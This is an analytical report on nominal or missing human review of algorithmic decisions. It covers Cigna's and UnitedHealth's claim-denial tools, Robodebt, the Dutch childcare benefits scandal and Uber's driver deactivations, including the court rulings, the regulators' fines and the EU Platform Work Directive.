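Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the denial letters for a $350 blood test. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would ordinarily have required a test.

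Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the patient's records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records too, but applied a condition that a patient with a first deficiency could never meet, so access to information does not by itself make a review sound.

Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would open the patient's file for the other 285,000. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, said that from a cost perspective it made sense for an insurer to deny everything and wait to see who appealed.

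ProPublica later described a letter to Cigna from Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers. She cited figures on prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, showing that patients eventually got about 80 per cent of those denials overturned. She suggested that if the figures were at all representative of Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx might be making people pay for care their insurance should cover. The figures may well not be representative, since PxDx reviews claims after treatment. But even if 80 per cent of the 15,000 appeals succeeded, they would reverse only 12,000 of Cigna's 300,000 denials, leaving 96 per cent in place.

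### The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The main facts about Cigna come from internal records, but the two sides in the case of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, still disagree about what the reviewers did. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the benefits of the public health insurance programme for older people. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

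Gene Lokken, an elderly man from Wisconsin, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He later received physical therapy, and UnitedHealth stopped covering his care. Appeals on his behalf failed. His estate and seven other plaintiffs are suing the company in Minnesota on behalf of everyone in the same position. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of medical professionals.

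UnitedHealth Group rejects this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as an aid to planning care, and its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies each of the central allegations.

| | Plaintiffs' allegations | UnitedHealth's account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the tool | To determine when coverage ends | To help staff and families plan care and discharge |
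| Who denies coverage | Staff who have to follow the prediction | Only physicians, who do not rely on the tool |
| Freedom to disagree | A target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and discipline or dismissal for departing from the prediction | Denies both |
| Basis of the decision | Data on other patients | The patient's own clinical information and Medicare's criteria |

If the alleged target existed, its effect would have depended on how managers applied it. One per cent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would have left staff almost no discretion. A target averaged over 100 such patients would have let staff allow 20 extra days in total, enough to give four patients five more days each. That would be some discretion, but very little for a group of old people recovering from serious illness.

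The plaintiffs' best-known figure, an error rate of 90 per cent, is much weaker evidence. They infer it from their allegation that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 50 patients appeal and 45 succeed. Assuming the appeal decisions are right, at least 45 denials were wrong, or 4.5 per cent. Nobody has examined the other 950, so the true rate could be anywhere between 4.5 and 99.5 per cent. The plaintiffs also claim that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

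UnitedHealth's description of its staff suggests a better arrangement than Cigna's. The company says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who receive eight to twelve weeks of training and review each patient's clinical information. Requiring a doctor only for denials favours the patient, unlike the Polish rule that required a justification only for departing from the computer's result. However, the physicians' training and formal authority do not show how much time they spend on each case.

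The tool can affect patients even if, as the company maintains, the physicians never rely on it. UnitedHealth acknowledges that care coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to check whether a stay is still medically necessary, although the coordinators have the final say over the schedule. Suppose the tool predicts a 14-day stay for one patient and a 25-day stay for another with the same needs. If a coordinator schedules each check two days before the predicted discharge, the first patient could lose coverage 11 days sooner.

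### What the Minnesota court has to decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court must decide whether the company kept that promise. In this case, the duty to have a human decide therefore comes from the insurer's contract, not a statute.

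This wording leaves open what it means to make a decision. UnitedHealth could say that a physician had decided even if the physician only copied the tool's date and signed each denial. In the parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs call nH Predict the "primary deciding factor", so they do not need to show that no physician took part. The court has not yet ruled on how much reliance on the tool would break the promise.

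However, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over evidence that could help answer this question. The company must produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce records, going back to November 2017, on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. It does not have to produce the tool's source code, data or rules.

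The personnel records are probably more useful than the code would be for determining whether review was nominal. The code could explain a prediction of 14 days, but only the records can show whether a coordinator who recommended 20 days got a warning from her manager. A patient who receives a denial letter normally cannot get such evidence. These plaintiffs litigated for more than two years to obtain the order.

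The order also cites a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase supports the plaintiffs' suspicion but does not show that the tool caused it. UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor and the tool at the same time, and the contractor's staff might have applied stricter standards even without the tool.

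In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that one measure of their loss is the amount customers overpaid for insurance because they did not get the professional review the company had promised. If the court accepts this, the plaintiffs may not have to prove how many more days of care each patient needed. Insurers would then also have a financial reason to employ reviewers who really decide.

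A judgment is still some way off. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent the whole group, and requires the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027.

### Robodebt and missing review

Cigna's process still required a doctor to click, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, largely removed the official who had previously checked suspected welfare overpayments. The software compared the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain the difference, the scheme could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result.

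Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in 13 fortnights and then claimed benefits for the other 13, when she had no work. She truthfully reported no income for those fortnights. Averaging assigns her A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500. Officials had previously investigated such differences, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the student had to find old payslips and prove that she owed nothing.

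This was missing review, which needs a different remedy from nominal review. Training reviewers or giving them more time would not have solved the problem, because often no one reviewed the decisive step. Adding an official who saw only the averaged income would have made the review nominal without helping the student. Even a careful official could not have made the calculation lawful. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme concluded in 2023 that it was neither fair nor legal.

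### Dutch childcare benefits and the choice of files

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, and that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Families who had made small administrative mistakes could have to repay large sums.

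An official who doesn't know why an applicant received a high score may search the file until they find something wrong. Selecting applicants by score can also be unfair even if every official works carefully. Suppose 50 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 50 of 1,000 foreign applicants made a minor mistake. The model selects 100 of the Dutch applicants and 400 of the foreign ones, and within each group, mistakes are equally common among selected and unselected applicants. Careful officials will then find five mistakes among the Dutch applicants and 20 among the foreign ones. Each finding is correct, but foreign applicants are four times as likely to face a demand for repayment.

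As with the biased shortlists, no official could discover this from a single file. Someone would have to compare the selected files with a random sample of the others.

### Explaining only disagreement

In Britain, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases immigration officials should pursue. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests and reported in 2024 that officials had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

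If this is accurate, IPIC has the same imbalance as the Polish software. This is a reason for concern, but it does not show how often British officials disagree with IPIC, because the Polish counsellors were under other pressures too. The Home Office could test whether the required explanation discourages officials from overriding IPIC by asking half of them to explain every decision for a month and comparing the two groups' override rates.

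### What cases cannot show

Cases like these come to light because something went wrong and somebody noticed. Van Terheyden was a physician who recognised a poor medical argument and kept appealing a $350 bill. Most patients would have paid it, and no journalist would have heard of them. An insurer whose doctors read every file would be unlikely to attract an investigation.

These cases can therefore show how review becomes nominal, but not how often it does. If journalists find five insurers whose doctors sign denials unread, there may be no others or 50 more. ProPublica's sources said that similar systems had existed in various forms throughout the industry, and Muney said that his team had built one at UnitedHealthcare before he joined Cigna. UnitedHealthcare did not directly address whether it uses such a system. Even confirmation that it does would not show how many of its denials go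 through the system.

The cases are also limited evidence of what causes rubber-stamping. Cigna counted how many cases its doctors cleared, but insurers with careful reviewers may do the same. To learn whether such scorecards lead to rubber-stamping, researchers would have to compare companies that use them with similar companies that do not. The witnesses also have their own interests. Former employees may hold grudges, and UnitedHealth's account of its reviewers relies on declarations by its own staff.

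Without waiting for a patient to complain, a regulator could check the system logs for a random sample of an insurer's denials to see how often nobody had opened the patient's file. If nobody had opened the file in 60 of 300 sampled denials, the regulator could estimate that the same was true of between about 16 and 25 per cent of all that insurer's denials.

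## Human review of algorithmic management in platform work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, suspend or dismiss workers. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms depend on it because their drivers and riders receive jobs through an app and may never meet a manager. Deactivation, the temporary or permanent closing of a worker's account, immediately stops the income earned through it.

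The investigations of health insurers used records of what information reviewers had and how long their reviews took. Courts and regulators need similar evidence to judge deactivations of platform workers' accounts, and Uber lost an important case in 2023 largely because it produced so little of it.

### From fraud flag to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a bridge on a ride-hailing driver's usual route closes for repairs, so four of her trips in one week are longer than normal and each passenger pays €4 extra. The software compares her routes with a map that still shows the bridge as open, and flags her for inflating fares. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, lists suspected detours of this kind among Uber's grounds for suspending drivers.

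A platform could involve a person at several points:

| Stage | Who could step in | What that person would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud flag | An employee who checks flags before the software acts on them | The four routes and fares |
| Temporary suspension | An employee on duty | The same data and the reason for the flag |
| Investigation | One or two members of a risk team | The driver's trip history and any complaints from passengers |
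| Permanent deactivation | The risk team or a manager | The team's conclusion |
| Appeal | A support employee or a new reviewer | The driver's explanation and her photograph of the closed bridge |
| Complaint or lawsuit | A regulator or judge | Whatever records the platform kept |

The driver could explain the detours on the first day, but in this sequence nobody asks her about them until she appeals. If the appeal takes ten days, a €16 dispute costs her €1,200.

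More time would not necessarily help the earlier reviewers. Someone who studied the routes for an hour would still see four unexplained detours unless they also looked up road closures or called the driver. Calling is probably the better check, because the driver knows why they took the detours, and a reviewer can't look up every possible explanation.

### What Uber's risk team did

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three judgments on drivers' requests for information from the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, supported the drivers. One judgment concerned four people whose accounts Uber had closed for fraud. Uber had sent each of them a message saying the decision was final, and three of the four messages gave no details of what the driver had done.

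BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes the procedure that Uber presented to the court. Software called ERAF first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts and circumstances beyond the information the software had before confirming or ruling out fraud.

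The court held that Uber had based its decisions about three of the drivers exclusively on automated processing. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Yet the procedure is fairly good on paper, since it gives the decision to people, requires them to look at other evidence and uses two reviewers.

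According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, Uber had a risk team in Kraków and claimed to investigate every fraud signal manually. The court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber stated that it had interviewed the driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

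ADCU's press release *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* claims that the court found the human review "nothing more than a symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes the finding in similar terms. WageIndicator says more cautiously that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic, which means the Kraków team may have worked carefully but Uber failed to prove it.

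That finding is still significant because it puts the burden of proof on the company that holds the records. Uber could have offered case notes or the share of fraud flags its employees rejected as evidence. Austria's Federal Administrative Court was easier to satisfy in the later AMAS case, although advisers in that case interviewed every jobseeker.

An interview is good evidence of review, but it can also be a formality. An employee who has already made up his mind might ask the driver only whether she took a longer route, and record her "yes" as a confession. If he asked why she took it, he would learn about the bridge. If a court treated every conversation as proof of real review, platforms would have a reason to hold many short, useless ones.

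A reviewer might also find the road closure without calling the driver, and a judge would have no good reason to dismiss that work as symbolic. The judgment does not require an interview in every case. Contacting the driver was one way for Uber to prove real involvement, and the company had offered little other proof.

### Explanations, trade secrets and penalty payments

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on all three judgments, Metikoš (2023) reports that the drivers asked how the software matched them with passengers, calculated fares and scored them for probable fraud. The court granted most of the requests. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and the general weight of each, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons.

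The driver in the invented case might then learn that detours accounted for most of her fraud score, and send the photograph of the bridge.

Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Uber added that dishonest drivers could use the information to evade its checks. This concern is serious because a driver who learns that the software flags detours longer than 2 km could add 1.9 km to every trip. However, it supports keeping only the exact threshold secret, not the reason for a particular accusation. The court similarly held that a complete refusal to disclose was neither necessary nor proportionate.

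However, the right to this information applied only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because software can have a crucial influence even when a person takes the final decision. He contrasts it with a 2020 ruling in which the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for information even though the decision at issue was not fully automated. Mike cites a later review of European case law showing that national courts still disagree about this.

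Under this rule, a company that adds real human review owes less information about its software. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver, so the court did not find that it had wrongly refused the driver's request for an explanation. The driver already knew the accusation from Uber's message, but an interview does not necessarily reveal how the software arrived at it.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court had already ordered Ola to explain to drivers the logic of a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reports that the ruling concerned the data behind suspensions and wage penalties. A platform can therefore be required to explain a cut to a driver's pay as well as the closure of her account.

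On 5 October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, the explanation required by the appeal judgment. According to ADCU, Uber had supplied only more information about the human review and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in accumulated penalties, equivalent to 146 days at €4,000 a day, and another €4,000 for each further day of delay.

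Uber maintained that it had flagged the accounts because of "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Uber fined 584000 in penalty payments for lack of transparency*. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business model. The penalties were unusually high for two individuals, but most drivers could not have pursued the case that far without support from a union and a campaign group.

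### Decisions repeated many times a day

Permanent deactivation happens once, so a person can reasonably be expected to decide it. Platforms also make many smaller decisions, such as which driver to offer a ride. Biber (2024) writes in *Between Humans and Machines* that the Amsterdam court treated assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers as automated decisions, along with fraud scores and deactivation.

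Having a person decide every ride offer would be impractical. If a platform offers 1,000 drivers 30 rides a day each, spending one minute on each offer would take 500 hours a day. Passengers would also have to wait for the reviewer before a driver could set out.

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ruled on algorithmic management in two food delivery cases in 2021. In June, it fined Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery platform Glovo, €2.6 million. The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly informed riders about its rating system or ensured that the results were accurate. Foodinho also lacked procedures for riders to obtain human intervention and contest decisions, including decisions that excluded them from work. In July, the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million, partly for not being transparent about the algorithms that assigned orders and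 shifts.

These decisions address how workers can lose work without being deactivated. Suppose a rider's score falls, so she can book shifts only after higher-rated colleagues, and her week shrinks from 30 hours to 15. Her account is still open, but she has lost half her income. She needs someone who can check and correct the score, since reviewing one missed order would help her very little.

Mike, who discusses both Italian decisions, draws a similar distinction. In his view, simply not selecting someone for a transaction does not affect that person significantly enough to trigger Article 22, but flagging, downranking or penalising a worker can, because it changes the worker's standing and future access to work. This distinction keeps the reviewers' task manageable, but it is less clear in practice. If software passes over the same rider 200 times because of where she lives, she may lose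 as much as a colleague with a low score. Mike's proposal to judge automated steps by their cumulative effect would cover her case.

A Dutch collective action may test how far the prohibition extends. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), the claimant alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention. If a court agreed, Uber would need an exemption for decisions that people could not realistically make by hand, and would probably have to offer review of disputed cases or patterns.

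### The 2026 fine on Uber

The largest case on deactivation began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint led to three fines, imposed in the Netherlands because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists them as €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, and €824,990,000 in the decision on deactivations.

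The Dutch data protection authority decided to fine Uber on 17 August 2026 and announced the decision four days later. The case concerned events from 2018 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that there were 171 French complainants. It also reports that Uber was found to have made prohibited automated decisions about drivers and to have not sufficiently informed them about automated decision-making. Uber has since stopped the violations. It has appealed, and there is no final court decision.

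The authority distinguished two reasons for deactivation. Suspected fraud led to automatic temporary suspension. Low customer ratings did too, and led to permanent deactivation if they persisted. In both situations, CNIL reports a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it did not permanently close accounts for fraud without human review. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers in Europe it had deactivated for low ratings in 2021.

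The authority's and Uber's positions on fraud are partly compatible. If software suspended a driver on Monday and a risk team closed her account on Thursday, both the authority's finding about suspensions and Uber's claim about permanent deactivations could be correct. Under that finding, the suspension would be a prohibited decision even if a person later reviewed the case. On low ratings, the authority and Uber contradict each other. Logs showing whether an employee approved each closure should help settle that disagreement.

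The figure of 126 covers one reason for deactivation in one year, so it does not show how many people the violations affected. The €825 million fine covers five years and also fraud suspensions. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives more than €6.5 million per driver, leaves out everyone whom Uber suspended and later reinstated. Even a suspension of a few days can seriously affect a driver who pays for a car by the month.

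The size of the fine also reflects Uber's turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates the fine at about 1.85 per cent of turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4 per cent. A court could still reduce the fine if it found the violations less extensive than the authority did.

The fine does not settle how much human review a deactivation needs, because CNIL's description and the Dutch authority's own statement to Reuters both describe decisions made with no human involvement. Hunton, a law firm, writes instead that the decisions lacked "meaningful human involvement", which might suggest that the authority had found someone's review inadequate. An employee who spent ten seconds on each suspension would present a different case from one with no human involvement, closer to that of the Kraków team.

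That question could still arise on appeal. If Uber proves that an employee approved every permanent deactivation, the court will have to examine what the employee did. If Uber instead argues that brief suspensions do not affect drivers significantly, the court may have to decide how long a suspension must last to do so. A one-hour suspension might cost a driver €15, whereas the five-day suspension in the invented case cost the driver €600.

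The drivers also receive none of the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain information, is preparing a class action for compensation, so a driver who lost her income in 2018 may wait many years for any money.

### What the numbers reveal about appeals

The best measure of deactivation errors would follow a random sample of suspended drivers, including those who never complained, and have independent reviewers examine their cases. The figures from the disputes with Uber cover much more selective groups:

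| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 cases since 2018 | Drivers who told ADCU that Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud | Drivers who did not contact the union, and whether each accusation was wrong |
| 171 complainants | French drivers in the complaint behind the 2026 fine | Other drivers suspended in France and elsewhere |
| 126 drivers in 2021 | Deactivations in Europe for low ratings, according to Uber | Fraud cases, temporary suspensions and other years |
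| 6 drivers in 2021 | Drivers whom a Dutch court ordered Uber to reinstate | Whether Uber would have won if it had defended the case |

The first figure comes from Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*, which reports it as the union's own count. People who believe they are innocent are more likely to ask a union for help than those who know they cheated, so the count may include many real errors. But nobody can calculate an error rate without the total number of fraud deactivations. If 1,000 deactivations were wrongful and there were no other errors, the error rate would be 50 per cent out of a total of 2,000, but 1 per cent out of 100,000.

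The six reinstatements are also weak evidence about whether the accusations were true. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused* (2021) reports that the court ruled by default because Uber did not attend the hearing. Uber said it had learned of the case only a week earlier. The court ordered Uber to reinstate the accounts of five British drivers and one Dutch driver without hearing Uber's evidence of fraud.

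Even complete statistics on a platform's own appeals would not show how many mistakes affected people who never appealed, as with UnitedHealth's denials. A successful appeal does not prove a mistake either, because some drivers may have broken a rule and received a second chance. The platform could reinstate someone after a software error, a warning or a new identity check, so it would have to publish the reason for the result of each appeal as well as the result.

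A message that calls the decision final, as Uber's messages did, discourages drivers from appealing. Some drivers may move to a competing app instead. The time until reinstatement matters as much as the success rate, because a driver who wins an appeal after six weeks may already have sold her car.

Mistaken deactivation can have effects beyond the app. ADCU points out that ride-hailing companies in London must notify the transport authority, which licenses drivers, when they dismiss one. The authority could therefore receive a fraud accusation before anyone has listened to the driver's explanation.

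### When a platform has reason to act quickly

Platforms have a good argument for suspending some drivers before a full investigation. If a passenger reports an assault, it could be dangerous to let the driver pick up another passenger while an employee reviews the report. Someone who has stolen a driver's login might also take many trips before a review finishes.

Suppose 100 drivers face serious safety complaints, and 20 of the complaints are true. If all 100 are suspended for an hour while a reviewer makes the first calls, the 80 innocent drivers lose €15 each, or €1,200 in total. Many of them would probably accept that cost to keep 20 dangerous people off the road. If the suspension lasts ten days because no reviewer is available, the innocent drivers lose €96,000. The need to act quickly justifies the first hour of suspension, but not the rest of the ten days.

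Platforms seldom need to act as quickly on suspected fare fraud. In the invented case, the platform could withhold the disputed €16 and let the driver keep working while it arranges to speak to her. Immediate suspension makes more sense if the suspected fraud is large or the money would be hard to recover. Low ratings are the weakest reason for automatic action because they accumulate over many trips, so the platform has time to arrange a review before it closes the account.

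The reviewer's task can also differ between suspension and permanent removal. An employee who suspends a driver for an hour needs to judge only whether the complaint is serious and plausible, but one who removes her permanently needs her explanation and the evidence against her. A minute might be enough time to decide on the suspension, but a permanent removal decided that quickly might be reviewed in name only.

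### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires people to make these decisions. Its rules on automated systems protect self-employed workers as well as employees, so a platform cannot avoid them by classifying its drivers as contractors. Articles 10 and 11 would give the driver with the closed bridge several protections that she lacked:

| Provision | What the platform must do | What could change for her |
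|---|---|---|
| Article 10, oversight | Provide enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions | An employee could cancel the suspension |
| Article 10, decision | Have a person decide on any restriction, suspension or termination of an account | Software could flag her but not suspend her |
| Article 11, explanation | Explain decisions that an automated system takes or supports, and provide a contact person | She could learn that the platform objects to her routes |
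| Article 11, written reasons | Give written reasons for a suspension or termination by the day it takes effect | She could answer the accusation at once |
| Article 11, review | Answer a request for review precisely and in writing within two weeks | An employee would have to respond to her photograph |

The directive's duty to explain is broader than the right the Amsterdam court recognised, because it also covers decisions that software only supports. A platform can't withhold an explanation by showing that an employee took the final decision. This would largely solve the problem Metikoš identified, at least for platform workers.

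The directive is less clear about what counts as an employee making a decision. Someone who presses "suspend" whenever a red flag appears has formally made the decision. The duty to provide enough competent staff would make this practice harder to defend, but Article 10 sets no minimum time per case and does not require a conversation with the driver. To judge whether the employee really decided, courts may therefore need the kinds of evidence that were missing in the Uber case.

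The overseers' protection from adverse treatment could matter if a manager expects the risk team to confirm nearly every flag. But overseers would find the protection hard to use if the manager never mentioned overrides and just praised employees who finished more cases.

For ordinary decisions about rides and pay, the directive relies more on periodic oversight. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives. An evaluation could show that a closed bridge had led to 300 suspensions, or that riders from one district consistently received fewer orders. An employee who handles one case at a time might miss these patterns. The evaluations would be more useful if platforms reported how many suspended drivers they reinstated, how long it took, and why they reinstated them.

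A driver who normally works five days a week at €120 a day would lose €1,200 while waiting two weeks for the result of a review. Article 10 should prevent some of these losses by having a person make the initial decision, but only if that person hears the driver's explanation or checks something besides the flag.

California offers drivers much less. The National Law Review notes that SB 947, the state's law on automated discipline and dismissal, exempts gig workers. A ride-hailing driver in Los Angeles will therefore lack the right to a human check that a warehouse employee in the same city will have. Gig workers depend most directly on an app for their work, and they can lose their income just as suddenly as employees can.

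European drivers will depend on national legislation, because a directive does not normally impose duties directly on private companies. In a state that misses the 2 December 2026 deadline, a driver can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. But if the platform claims that an employee reviewed her case, the dispute is again over what that employee did.
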